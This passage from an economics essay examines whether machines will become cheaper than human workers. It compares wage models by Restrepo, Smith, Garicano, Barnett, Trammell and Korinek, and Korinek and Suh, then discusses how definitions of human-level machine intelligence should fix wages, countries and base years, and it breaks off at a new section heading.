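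Suppose the clerks earned $15 an hour before AGI and earn $20 afterwards. Their pay has risen by a third, but machines still match them on cost for settling disputes, because doing that work by machine also costs $20. Lower pay also doesn't save jobs if machine costs fall faster. The cost clause depends on the ratio of the wage to the machine cost, so evidence that pay is rising or falling does little to show whether the clause is met unless it is compared with the price of compute.

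Proposition 6 is about workers as a group, and some of them can lose badly, especially when algorithms are the binding constraint. Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers are sure to gain even as a group. Today's economy is already partly automated, so a comparison with a world without compute is a poor guide to the effects of moving from here to full automation. They point out that wages have fallen in the past when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. They also warn that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to stop paying workers what they add to output. Restrepo concedes that his proof depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce resources. If people in the AI-free zone had to compete with the AI economy for land, they might not match their old output.

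### Comparative advantage

Another argument that people will keep working relies on comparative advantage, the principle that a country can gain from trade even if its partner is better at producing everything. The economics writer Noah Smith applied this principle to machines in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts for the sake of argument that AI will be better than people at every task, but still thinks most people could have well-paid jobs, provided something limits the amount of AI and doesn't limit people.

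In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute can provide $1,000 worth of care in an hour-long medical appointment, while a human doctor can provide $200 worth. The same compute could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, so its owner won't rent it out for less than that. No clinic will pay $2,000 for $1,000 worth of care, so the clinic hires the human. AI care costs $2 for each dollar of value, so AI fails the cost clause in medicine even though it provides five times as much value per appointment as the doctor.

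Opportunity cost matters in Restrepo's model, but the model rules out this degree of specialisation in bottleneck work. In the textbook theory of trade between two countries, a large enough country produces both goods and sets their relative price. Likewise, as compute grows, it spreads from engineering into medicine until it earns the same in each. Suppose that happens at $1,500 an hour. The human doctor does a fifth as much as the AI, so an hour of the doctor's work saves $300 of compute and is worth that much. The doctor still has a job and earns more than before, but the AI is no longer more expensive than the doctor for the same work.

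Smith and Restrepo also disagree about how pay changes over time. Smith argues that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI's best uses and pushes its opportunity cost up "without limit", so people's pay could keep rising too. In Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of compute levels off at *A*, and wages level off with it. Smith's case rests partly on the world always having further valuable uses for the next unit of compute. Constant returns in Restrepo's model provide enough of these uses to keep the price of compute above zero, but not enough to make it rise.

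In the introduction to a 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith says he claimed only that jobs might survive, though many readers thought he was promising that they would survive whatever happened. He says one reason they might survive is a constraint that applies to AI and not to people. His two examples are a shortage of compute and restrictions on the energy or land that data centres can use, and he says both amount to a limit on data centres. He now reads the essay as an argument for setting some such limit in law, so that AI doesn't take resources people need to live.

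In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, a rebuttal published soon after the original essay, the AI blogger Steve Newman (2024) argues that the principle leaves out several costs of employing people. Human work may be worse as well as slower, which matters when the work uses something valuable. Few patients would choose a surgeon with a lower success rate, and few firms would give a van to a more dangerous driver. Explaining a job to a person may take longer than having an AI do it. The jobs in which people have an advantage may also change faster than people can retrain.

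The point about valuable inputs is the strongest objection to the tie. Restrepo's equation includes only a person's hours, so in it a clerk cannot lose the firm money. Suppose clerks who settle disputes make mistakes that cost $15 an hour more than the machines' mistakes. If the machine costs $20 an hour, an employer will pay a clerk at most $5. If the price of compute halves and the machine costs $10, the clerk would have to pay the employer $5 an hour to work, so machines are strictly cheaper at any positive wage. Clerks might still find work on invoices if mistakes there cost almost nothing, and a milestone that covers every task would not be met until machines were strictly cheaper at those jobs too. But cheaper compute now brings that milestone closer, which it could not do in the three-task example.

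Newman and Smith continued the discussion by email, and Newman (2024) published the exchange as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. Newman asked why a planner who cared only about material wealth would spend anything on keeping people alive when the same resources could build more chip factories. Smith answered that comparative advantage needs a limit on how much compute can be built, and that whether such a limit exists depends on technology. He suggested that Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, might provide one. Newman replied that the world could still keep building factories, using the previous generation's designs if necessary.

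They ended up agreeing on most points. People should have plenty of work if something natural limits the supply of AI, or if governments limit it, for instance by capping the energy that data centres use. Governments could also share out the wealth so that people wouldn't need jobs. Without any of these, many people could become destitute, though Smith added that this would also require AI to replace human skills in every area. Newman said he did not expect a serious natural limit.

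More chip factories would lower the price of compute, but wages would fall with it, so the factories alone would not make machines cheaper than workers. Machines become strictly cheaper only when wages stop falling with the price of compute, for example because people can't live on less. "The case that machines become cheaper than any wage people would accept" covers that possibility.

### When compute has no price

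This assumes that compute is worth something. If *A* were zero, the compute-equivalent cost would also be zero, and no worker paid a positive wage could compete. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) works out when that could happen. It builds on *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023), which models firms where less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they cannot solve to more knowledgeable people. In that model, AI turns compute into agents that all have the same fixed level of knowledge.

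In Garicano's version, every solved problem is worth 1. A person with a knowledge level of 0.6 solves 60% of the problems they meet, and the AI's level is, say, 0.8. People's earnings depend on whether the economy has more problems than compute, and on whether the AI is autonomous, meaning it can deal with a problem without human involvement.

When compute is scarce, problems are free, and a unit of compute rents for the 0.8 it can earn alone. The person at 0.6 asks the AI for help with the 40% of problems that are too hard. If each question takes a quarter of a unit of compute, the help costs 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.08. Together they solve 80% of the problems, which leaves the person 0.72 after paying for the help. The person and the help cost 0.8 in total, the same as the AI would cost by itself, so the tie also appears in this model.

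When autonomous AI has more compute than problems to work on, some compute sits idle and its rent falls to zero. Problems are now scarce, so owners of AI will pay up to 0.8 for the right to work on one, and a person at 0.6 would have to match that. Even with free help from the AI, the person would earn 0.8 from the problem and spend it all on the right to work on it. Everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, and those who know more handle the problems it cannot solve. The right to work on a problem is like the valuable inputs in Newman's objection, since employers won't give it to someone who makes less of it.

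When compute is this abundant, AI is cheaper than the people it displaces at any wage above zero. It still isn't HLMI while some people know more than it does. As the AI's level approaches 1, the number of such people falls towards zero, so AI becomes as capable as all human workers and cheaper than them at the same time.

A glut has almost the opposite effect if the AI is not autonomous. Every problem then needs a person to exercise judgement, take responsibility or do something physical. Human time becomes scarce, and all income goes to people. Their wages move closer together, because expertise adds less when everyone has a highly capable assistant for free. In Garicano's example, AI beat radiologists on some benchmarks by 2017, yet demand for radiologists and their pay are at record highs. AI that isn't autonomous wouldn't qualify as HLMI at any price, because the survey question is about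 unaided machines.

Smith argues that compute will always have an opportunity cost because its supply is always finite, but in a glut its price is zero even though the supply is finite. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a different model, where a fixed stock of compute earns a lasting rent only if the amount of work it can process is a binding limit. Restrepo rules out a glut by assumption, because in his model more compute always produces proportionally more output in the long run.

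Garicano doubts that a glut would last, because entrepreneurs can create new problems for AI to solve. To create one, somebody has to turn a vague need into a job with a clear specification, supply the data, check the result and accept liability, all at a cost *C*. If *C* is less than the AI's success rate, creating problems is profitable, and entrepreneurs keep doing it until compute is scarce again. Compute then rents for the success rate minus *C*. If the success rate is 0.8 and *C* is 0.3, the rent is 0.5, and people's work has value because it saves compute. If *C* is 0.9, nobody creates new problems and the rent stays at zero.

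Better AI raises the success rate, and it may also lower *C* by helping to write specifications and check results. Both changes make compute scarcer and so support wages. On Garicano's account, more capable AI can therefore move the economy away from the one regime in which machines are sure to undercut people. Liability and access to data are harder for AI to improve, and if they kept *C* high, a glut of compute could persist however capable the machines became.

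## The case that machines become cheaper than any wage people would accept

In the three-task example, the clerk's wage fell from $20 to $10 an hour when the price of compute halved, and clerks still settled disputes at the same cost as machines. If the price of compute halves twice more, clerks will have to work for $5 and then $2.50 an hour to match the machines. At some point the wage will no longer pay for food and housing, and clerks won't be able to accept less. Machines need electricity, hardware and space, but these may cost less than keeping a person alive.

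Machines can become strictly cheaper than people if people won't work below a certain wage. Restrepo's result, that wages settle at the cost of replacing a worker with compute, assumes that people accept whatever wage this produces. Suppose instead that clerks won't work for less than $12 an hour. Machines need ten units of compute to do an hour of dispute work, so clerks can match their cost until compute falls to $1.20 a unit. Below that price, machines are strictly cheaper at all three tasks. Davidson's argument from falling compute prices therefore works again once wages reach a floor.

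### Barnett's argument

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Matthew Barnett made the best-known case that machines will become cheaper than any wage people would accept. He defines AGI as technology that can replace people in all work, including physical work and any jobs people invent later. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below the subsistence wage within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. These numbers are his personal judgements, informed by economic theory but not calculated from a model.

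Barnett starts from a standard production function,

*Y* = *T* × *L*<sup>*a*</sup> × *K*<sup>*b*</sup>,

where *Y* is output, *T* is the level of technology, *L* is labour and *K* is physical capital such as factories and roads. The wage is what one more worker adds to output, *aTL*<sup>*a*−1</sup>*K*<sup>*b*</sup>. Since *a* is less than one, this amount shrinks as *L* grows. AGIs do the same work as people, so Barnett counts them in *L*, and a flood of them leaves each worker with less equipment to use. With *a* at two thirds and *b* at one third, a thousand times as many workers sharing the same capital would cut the clerk's $30 to $3.

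Something like this could happen quickly, because the world's supply of compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would require extensive planning and slow permits. Cunningham, who also treats AGI as extra labour, imagines 100 million human-equivalent AGIs in about 2030, with the number doubling every year, which would increase it a thousandfold in a decade. But AGIs could build factories too, and Cunningham expects capital to grow along with output. If *a* and *b* add up to one, production has constant returns to scale, and wages stay the same when labour and capital grow in proportion.

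This result changes if production also needs land, or something else that investment can't increase. Then *a* and *b* add up to less than one, and wages fall even when labour and capital grow together. Barnett thinks the world economy worked like this for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, when growing populations shared limited farmland and wages kept returning to subsistence. Innovation then outpaced population growth and wages rose. He expects AGI to speed up innovation, which might keep wages high for many years after AGI is widely used.

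Barnett is pessimistic about wages in the long run because he expects innovation to run out. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology approaches its physical limits, nothing would offset the effect of crowding on wages. When all workers were human, starvation limited that effect: if wages fell below subsistence, people died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. AGIs would remove this limit by replacing the lost workers. Wages could then fall to the cost of sustaining an AGI, which Barnett expects to be lower than the cost of sustaining a person, since people get tired and did not evolve for office work.

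Comparative advantage does not rule out machines becoming cheaper than any wage people would accept. Barnett points out that people's gain from trading with AGIs could be smaller than the price of a meal.

### Competing for land

Cheap machines would probably make food cheaper too, so a clerk who earned less might not go hungry. That depends on how much land the clerk and the machine each need. Suppose that feeding a clerk for a year takes 2,000 square metres of farmland and $1,000 of other inputs. A machine that does the same job takes 100 square metres for servers and solar panels, and $10,000 of other inputs. The clerk can earn at most what the machine costs.

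| Yearly rent per square metre | Machine cost (most the clerk can earn) | Cost of the clerk's food |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $10,100 | $3,000 |
| $5 | $10,500 | $11,000 |
| $10 | $11,000 | $21,000 |

At a rent of $1, the clerk eats comfortably and can undercut the machine. At about $4.70, the whole wage goes on food, and at $10 it buys only half of what the clerk needs. If *r* is the rent, the share of the food bill that the wage can cover is

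(10,000 + 100*r*) / (1,000 + 2,000*r*).

As land becomes more expensive, this share falls towards 100/2,000, or one twentieth. Barnett describes such a scenario, in which so many AGIs need land for computer hardware that people can no longer afford land to grow food.

The clerk can also lose without land becoming more expensive. If the machine's other inputs fall from $10,000 to $1,000, it costs $1,100 a year at a rent of $1, while the clerk's food still costs $3,000. Robots could also make farming cheaper, but the clerk would still need twenty times as much land as the machine. If the machine needed more land than the clerk, the long-run result would reverse, because more expensive land would favour people.

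### How much land holds wages down

Land is still a small part of the economy. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put the share of income that goes to natural resources below 5% and find no appreciable rise. People use energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth. If the fixed resource has an exponent of 0.05 in Barnett's production function, and labour and capital both grow 5,000-fold with no improvement in technology, wages fall by about a third, which takes the clerk's $30 to roughly $20. Labour and capital would have to grow 10<sup>20</sup>-fold to bring it down to $3.

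This calculation holds the resource share at 5% however crowded the world gets. If the economy can't easily make do with less land or energy per machine, the share rises towards 100% as machines multiply, and wages can fall much faster. Trammell and Korinek think resources are unlikely to constrain the economy this tightly in the foreseeable future. Barnett's 1 in 3 chance within 20 years therefore has to rest mainly on a shortage of factories and equipment. A shortage of land better supports his longer forecast, though even a century may be too short for land to become that scarce.

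The review also gives a condition under which wages rise despite the land constraint when all technological progress goes into machines. With a resource share of 5%, wages rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below 20. At an elasticity of 20, a 1% rise in wages relative to machine rents leads employers to use about 20% more machines per worker. Wages would fall if AGI made people and machines even closer substitutes, which it might. But being able to do every task doesn't guarantee this, because machines could still be a thousand times better than people at some tasks and only twice as good at others.

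### Returns to scale and substitutability

Trammell tries to explain why people with firm opinions about full automation reach opposite conclusions about wages. His post sorts the possibilities by two properties of the economy. The first is returns to scale, meaning whether doubling both people and machines doubles output, or yields more or less than that. The second is how closely machines substitute for people. If they are perfect substitutes, the work of people and machines adds together. If they are imperfect substitutes, machines can still keep output growing by themselves, but people contribute something slightly different, which becomes more valuable as machines multiply.

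| Trammell's table | Imperfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing returns | Unclear | Wages fall |
| Constant returns | Wages rise | Unclear |
| Increasing returns | Wages rise | Wages rise |

The next table uses simple production functions to show how much these cases differ. *M* is the number of machines and *N* is the number of people, with technology held fixed. Wages are in units of output, for *N* = 1.

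| Case | Output | No machines | 100 machines | 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant returns, imperfect substitutes | (√*M* + √*N*)² | 1 | 11 | 101 |
| Constant returns, perfect substitutes | *M* + *N* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Decreasing returns, perfect substitutes | √(*M* + *N*) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Increasing returns, perfect substitutes | (*M* + *N*)² | 2 | 202 | 20,002 |

Wages reliably fall only when returns are decreasing and machines are perfect substitutes for workers. Trammell thinks people have something close to this in mind when they ask why anyone would hire them if a robot could do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. They are right about a single occupation, because adding many robots to one line of work lowers the value of that work. But under constant returns, the argument doesn't hold for the whole economy. A kilowatt-hour could then produce a lot of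 valuable goods, so power companies would charge a lot for it, and the robot would not be cheap to run.

With constant returns and machines that are perfect substitutes for workers, adding machines doesn't change the wage, but theory doesn't determine the wage's level. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants with the same skills as the existing population. Wages return to their old level once there is enough equipment for everyone. If it takes a lot of capital to build a robot and little to equip a worker, wages can end up higher than before.

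Barnett commented on the post that its conditions for falling wages were almost exactly his own. Trammell replied that he took no position on how likely those conditions were, but that he might be more pessimistic than Barnett because he saw another way for wages to fall.

### Capital that leaves workers behind

That other way needs no shortage of land. People work with equipment, and its owners can move their capital elsewhere. Suppose there are two ways to produce the same goods, one with robots alone and the other with people and equipment. Total output is

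*Y* = *P*(1 − *z*)*K* + (*zK*)<sup>*α*</sup>*N*<sup>1−*α*</sup>,

where *P* is what a unit of capital produces in the robot sector and *z* is the share of capital that goes into equipment for people. Investors divide their capital so that it earns the same return in both sectors. When *P* rises, they move capital into robots until the equipment that remains is scarce enough to earn as much as a robot does.

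If *α* is one third, quadrupling *P* cuts the equipment per worker to an eighth and halves the wage. The clerk is as skilled as before but now shares a computer with seven colleagues. A hundredfold rise in *P* cuts the wage to a tenth. Restrepo's proof that total wages can't fall doesn't apply here because it assumes compute and human skill are the only scarce resources.

Trammell and Korinek call technology of this kind "labor-depleting". Wages can still rise if the methods that use people also improve. If *α* is one third, labour productivity in those methods has to grow more than half as fast as robot productivity. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, finding that income from work does not have to vanish as the last human tasks disappear if workers become productive enough or capital grows enough. But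 AI developers have a strong reason to improve the robot-only methods first, because those can expand without new hires.

### Korinek and Suh's wage collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how wages change all the way to full automation. They divide work into small, unchanging tasks and rank these by complexity, which they interpret as the compute a machine needs to perform the task. Machines can do tasks up to a level of complexity that rises steadily over time. In those tasks, a unit of capital does the same work as a unit of labour, while the more complex tasks still require people.

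Automation at first raises wages through the productivity effect, but the displacement effect later outweighs it and wages fall. When the automated share of tasks reaches *K*/(*K* + *L*), people are no longer scarce. Some return to automated tasks alongside machines, and a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital. With ten units of capital for every unit of labour, this happens when machines can do 91% of tasks. In one of the paper's examples with this ratio, wages fall by about 85% after automation passes roughly 83% of tasks.

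Whether wages must fall this far depends on how complex human tasks can get. Korinek and Suh argue that complexity may be bounded because the human brain has finite computing power. In that case, every task is automated by a definite date, and wages collapse however much people save and invest. If complexity is unbounded, some tasks are always left for people, and the outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. With their parameters, wages eventually collapse if the share of tasks left for people shrinks by more than 18% a year. If it shrinks more slowly, wages grow forever, and they grow fastest when the share shrinks by 9% a year. In their business-as-usual scenario, the share shrinks by 1% a year and output grows by about 2%.

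The collapse need not be permanent. In one scenario, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse within a few years, then start rising again around year nine, once investment has caught up. Society can also create such a tail by reserving jobs such as priest or judge for people.

Readers may also take "collapse" to mean a lower wage than the model produces. Under the paper's parameters, the wage falls 64%, from about 1.4 to 0.5. A clerk earning $30 an hour would then earn about $11, which is poor pay in a rich country but well above what it takes to stay alive.

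A fixed resource such as minerals makes the outcome worse. Investors keep adding machines until the return on them just covers savers' impatience and the machines' wear, which together come to 0.14 in the paper. Wages settle at the same 0.14, or about $3 for the clerk on the same scale, even if there are always tasks that machines can't do. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* adds that new AI makes last year's AI less valuable, and investors need compensation for that loss. If this doubled the rate at which machines lose value, wages would settle at 0.24, or about $5. But machines become obsolete only while innovation continues, so this effect wouldn't protect wages in the distant future that worries Barnett.

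Trammell rejects Korinek and Suh's attempt to calculate where wages end up. They fit a production function to today's economy, then change how easily capital replaces labour while holding another parameter fixed. Trammell sees no particular reason to hold that parameter fixed rather than some combination of the two, and a different choice can give an arbitrarily different wage. He says he confirmed this with Korinek, and the review he and Korinek wrote together repeats the criticism.

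The review's version starts from the fact that nobody can directly observe how much technology multiplies the productivity of labour. One calibration could contain the term (*BL*)<sup>*ρ*</sup>, where *L* is labour, *B* is that multiplier and *ρ* measures how easily capital replaces labour. Another could contain *a*<sub>1</sub>(*a*<sub>2</sub>*BL*)<sup>*ρ*</sup>, with *a*<sub>2</sub> chosen so that the two terms are equal today. Both then fit current data equally well, but after full automation, when *ρ* becomes one, the wage is *B* in the first and *a*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub>*B* in the second. At the elasticity of 0.5 that Korinek and Suh use, *ρ* starts at −1 and *a*<sub>2</sub> equals *a*<sub>1</sub>. Setting *a*<sub>1</sub> to 2 makes the later wage four times as high, and setting it to a half makes it a quarter as high. The clerk's $11 therefore illustrates the mechanism and is not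 a forecast.

While people are scarce, machines are cheaper at the tasks they can do but can't yet do the rest. Wages then fall to the return on capital before machines can do the last tasks, so when machines can do everything, they cost exactly as much as people. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is defined as machines being cheaper than human workers at every task, would therefore require people to turn down the wage on offer.

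### Subsistence and what people would accept

The subsistence wage doesn't reliably show when people would turn down work, because a desperate person's reservation wage could be well below it in the short run. Someone who is starving may accept half a day's food for a day's work, since half is better than nothing. But people can't undercut machines this way indefinitely, because those who earn too little to live on eventually die or become too weak to work.

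People with other income can keep working for less than subsistence wages indefinitely. A clerk whose pension covers food and rent could spend decades settling disputes for $2 an hour, undercutting a machine that costs $3 an hour. Barnett stresses that his forecast is about wages and not welfare, since people could live well on dividends, government payments or charity. Trammell also expects most people's income to eventually come from investments or redistribution. If they are right, the price of food sets no minimum for wages, and a wage below subsistence doesn't show that machines are cheaper than human workers.

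But other income also makes it easier to refuse bad jobs. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) argues that time stays scarce in an automated economy while the ways to spend it keep improving. The essay applies this to customers, who might turn down a free ride from a human driver because a robotaxi would be more pleasant. The same reasoning applies to workers. Someone who can afford entertainment far better than anything available today may refuse to spend an hour settling disputes for $3 and want $50 instead. Machines could then be cheaper than any wage people would accept because people had become rich, which is almost the opposite of Barnett's scenario.

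Employers may also stop making offers anyone would consider. In a June 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel suggested that future firms will organise production around AI workers that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow. Fitting a person into such a process would slow it down and make it less reliable. Trammell agreed that a person doing a tenth of a job could lower the quality or speed of the whole product. As with the costly mistakes in Newman's objection, if the resulting losses exceed what the machine costs, the machine is cheaper even if the clerk works for nothing.

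### Legal minimum wages

A minimum wage may be far above both subsistence and what people would accept. If the law requires employers to pay $15 an hour, a machine that costs $14 an hour is cheaper than any clerk they can legally hire, even if thousands of clerks would work for $10. On the market-wage reading, the cost clause is met for clerical work as soon as machine cost drops below $15. Without the law, it would have to drop below $10.

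Raising the minimum wage to $20 would therefore bring the date forward, even if the machines were no better or cheaper than before. The date would also differ between countries, and the survey's definition doesn't specify whose workers count. The instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption" may offer a solution. Respondents who ignore laws that slow the use of machines should arguably also ignore laws that speed it up, and compare machines with the wages people would accept if there were no minimum wage. But the wording doesn't settle this, and respondents could also reasonably use the wages employers actually pay.

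### Which wage, when nobody works

Suppose machines settle disputes for $5 an hour and no clerk will do it for less than $12. Employers hire no clerks, so there is no market wage to compare with the machines' cost. The last wage a clerk earned could stand in for it, but that might be decades old. Employers would pay a clerk at most $5, the cost of the machine, so using that figure instead would always produce a tie. It would also be strange to conclude that machines are no cheaper than human workers when employers hire no clerks because machines cost less.

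The reservation wage gives the clause a meaning here. To have a person do the work, an employer would have to pay at least $12, so $12 is what human work costs, whether or not anyone buys it. Machines are cheaper by $7. In terms of the compute-equivalent cost, machines are strictly cheaper at everything a worker can do when

price of compute × CEU < reservation wage.

The left side is the most an employer would pay for the worker's time, and the right side is the least the worker would accept. If the left side is greater, the worker has a job, and the right comparison is the market wage. If it is smaller, the worker has no job, and the right comparison is the reservation wage. The clause can therefore be evaluated in both cases. The two wages are equal at the point where people stop working, so the result doesn't change abruptly when the comparison switches from one to the other.

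For HLMI, machines have to be cheaper than workers in general. It makes more sense to compare their cost with the wage that would attract enough people to do a substantial share of the work than with the lowest wage anyone would accept. A retired clerk who enjoys the company might settle disputes for nothing, and since no machine can cost less than nothing, one such volunteer per task would prevent HLMI under the second comparison. If a thousand clerks would work for nothing but the economy needs a million, employers would have to pay the lowest wage the millionth clerk would accept, which might be $12.

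Reservation wages also depend on policy. If a government introduces a basic income and clerks who used to accept $12 now hold out for $18, a machine that costs $15 becomes cheaper than any wage they would accept. The cost clause is then met for their work, even though the machines haven't changed.

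## The case for measuring cost against a fixed wage

A basic income can bring a cost-based milestone closer, and a fall in pay can push it further away, even if the machines don't change. Forecasters can avoid both effects by comparing machine costs with wages in a stated year. Trammell's definition of full automation does this by requiring machines to work from inputs that "currently cost less than what humans currently earn" for the labour that goes into the same output.

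Read literally, Trammell's definition compares the full cost of using a machine with only the labour part of the price. Suppose a household pays $100 for a boiler repair, of which $60 goes to the engineer and the rest to parts and a van. The machine would have to do the repair for less than $60, including electricity, parts and everything else. This is stricter than it first looks, because the engineer also used parts, and the $60 doesn't include them.

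Using today's prices also leaves open Trammell's question of whether full automation would raise or lower wages. If his definition required machines to be cheaper than people at whatever wages automation led to, an economy in which pay had fallen to match machine cost would not count as fully automated, and he would have excluded one possible answer by definition.

### Why the milestone stops receding

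If a clerk's wage falls from $30 to $18, a machine that does the same work for $20 becomes more expensive than the clerk. It is still $10 cheaper than a wage fixed at $30, however far pay falls later.

Using a fixed wage also means that the human wage and the machine cost no longer stay equal in Restrepo's model. In the three-task example, halving the price of compute cut both the clerk's wage and the machine cost of settling disputes from $20 to $10. Against a fixed wage of $20, the machine now costs half as much as the clerk. Cheaper compute lowers only the machine's cost, so Davidson's argument from falling compute prices works again, without any assumption about the lowest wage people would accept. There is also no need to estimate a reservation wage for a job that people have left, and a new minimum wage doesn't change the date the milestone is reached.

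But a fixed wage can also make the milestone harder to reach. If clerks' wages rise to $60 while the machine costs $40, the machine is cheaper than the market wage but more expensive than a wage fixed at $30. Several of the models above allow wages to rise under full automation, so anyone who fixes the wage only to bring the milestone forward may delay it instead.

### Whether "feasibility, not adoption" already fixes the wage

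One could argue that the instruction in AI Impacts' surveys to "think feasibility, not adoption" already implies a fixed wage. Automation lowers pay mainly because employers buy machines, so a respondent who sets adoption aside has little reason to imagine lower pay and would naturally compare the cost of machines with current wages. The definition of full automation of labour by Grace and colleagues supports the same reading, because it requires only that the machines "could be built".

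According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), the 2016 survey's narrower milestones, such as AI writing a bestselling novel, counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could implement them within a year, whether or not it would choose to. A single lab automating a single task would hardly affect anyone's wages.

However, earlier automation may already have lowered pay by then, and respondents can ignore whether firms adopt the last machine without assuming that firms never adopted the earlier ones. A respondent who did imagine a world without any adoption would still not arrive at today's wage, because economies grew before AI and would presumably keep growing without it. If clerks' pay rose by 1% a year, $30 would become about $45 after forty years. The respondent would then have to choose between today's $30, the $45 of an economy without AI,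 and whatever clerks actually earned by then.

A definition can easily include a year. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2019, they gave new respondents a separate milestone, human-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than "the median human paid to do that task in 2019". The year fixes the standard of quality, but the definition has no cost clause. Researchers who had already answered in 2016 got the original HLMI wording, which has one. The new respondents' combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2060, and the returning respondents' reached it in 2076. The original milestone is stricter and should come later, but the returning group had only 49 people, so the gap is weak evidence of how they read the cost clause.

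So the feasibility instruction is compatible with a fixed wage but doesn't give one. A survey has to specify the year if respondents are meant to use that year's wages.

### What a definition has to specify

Forecasters have used a fixed wage before. In 2022, Nick Beckstead announced prizes from the Future Fund, a grantmaker, for analysis that changed its forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI). He described AGI as a world in which, for any job a person can do, some computer program can do it "for $25/hr or less". Open Philanthropy (2023), another grantmaker, ran a successor contest and required "roughly human cost or less" instead.

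One entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), restored a fixed number by interpreting human cost as less than $25 an hour. It gave AI a 16% chance of running that cheaply by 2043, provided the earlier steps in its argument had succeeded. This was the lowest of the ten probabilities it multiplied to reach a total of 0.4%. The other nine alone would give 2.5%.

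Their doubts were mostly about compute. They put the brain at 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, at least a hundred thousand times the figure Davidson used, and thought AGI might easily need ten thousand times more compute than that, or ten thousand times less. With compute needs this uncertain, raising the wage from $25 to $50 would have changed their answer only modestly.

Beckstead's $25 has no base year and no rule for inflation. Without an adjustment, inflation makes the threshold harder to meet every year. After twenty years of 2% inflation, $25 buys what about $17 bought at the start. A consumer price index can correct for this, but AI might change consumer prices a great deal. If cheap robots halved the cost of living, the indexed threshold would fall to $12.50, and a machine that still cost $20 would no longer qualify. Indexing to average pay instead would make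 the threshold depend on market wages again.

A single wage also fits some occupations badly. Suppose surgeons earn $150 an hour and carers $15. A machine that performs surgery for $40 an hour fails the $25 test, although it would save a hospital $110 an hour. A machine carer that costs $20 an hour passes, although human carers are cheaper. Giving each occupation its own base-year wage avoids both results, but some tasks belong to several occupations. If clerks on $20 and lawyers on $100 both file documents, the definition must say whose wage the machine has to beat. The clerk's is the sensible choice, since an employer who wanted only filing would hire a clerk.

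The choice of which country's wage to use can shift the date of the milestone by many years. Suppose a machine does an hour's worth of clerical work for $60. The table shows how long that cost would take to fall to each of three illustrative wages, depending on how fast it halves.

| Base-year wage | Cost halves every 2 years | Cost halves every 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| $30 (United States) | 2 years | 4 years |
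| $6 (middle-income country) | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| $1.50 (low-income country) | 10.6 years | 21.3 years |

A machine becomes cheaper than workers in a high-wage country before it does in a low-wage one. The delay is the time the machine's cost takes to halve, multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two wages. A twentyfold difference in pay takes 4.3 halvings to cover, whether the machine starts at $60 or $6,000. Chips sell on a world market, so a forecaster should convert the low wage at market exchange rates, without adjusting for cheaper food and housing. A milestone that covers human workers everywhere has to use the lowest wage on the list.

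By comparison, the choice of base year hardly matters, at least over short periods. If wages grow by 1% a year, moving the base year by a decade changes the wage by about 10%. With machine cost halving every two years, that shifts the milestone's date by three or four months. Informal definitions often leave out both country and year. For instance, Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes AGI as a brilliant expert who "works at below minimum wage".

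### Pricing finished work

A definition can avoid hourly wages by using the price of a finished job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) records what a professional charged for each of 240 freelance projects, ranging from game development to architecture. The average project cost about $633 and took 29 hours, or roughly $22 an hour.

Autoflation is the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of a bundle of projects when each project goes to the cheapest option, human or AI, that can complete it. Suppose three projects cost $200, $600 and $1,000 when people do them, and AI can complete only the first, for $20. The cost of the bundle falls from $1,800 to $1,620, so autoflation is 10%. The calculation uses the recorded human prices even if freelancers later cut their rates.

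The formula assigns an infinite cost to any project that AI fails to complete. A project counts as complete only if the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. Any cost clause needs a rule like this, because a low price means little if the work is bad. But a rule that requires equal quality can miss large changes. AI Impacts imagines AI that replaces every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply. Under that rule, the milestone would never be met, even though every hairdresser had been replaced. Counting any work that customers prefer at the price would be too generous, because customers already prefer many machine-made goods.

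Whichever rule a definition uses, it makes sense to take the standard of quality from the same year as the wage. Otherwise people who use AI to improve their own work would raise the standard that AI has to meet.

### Fixing input prices as well

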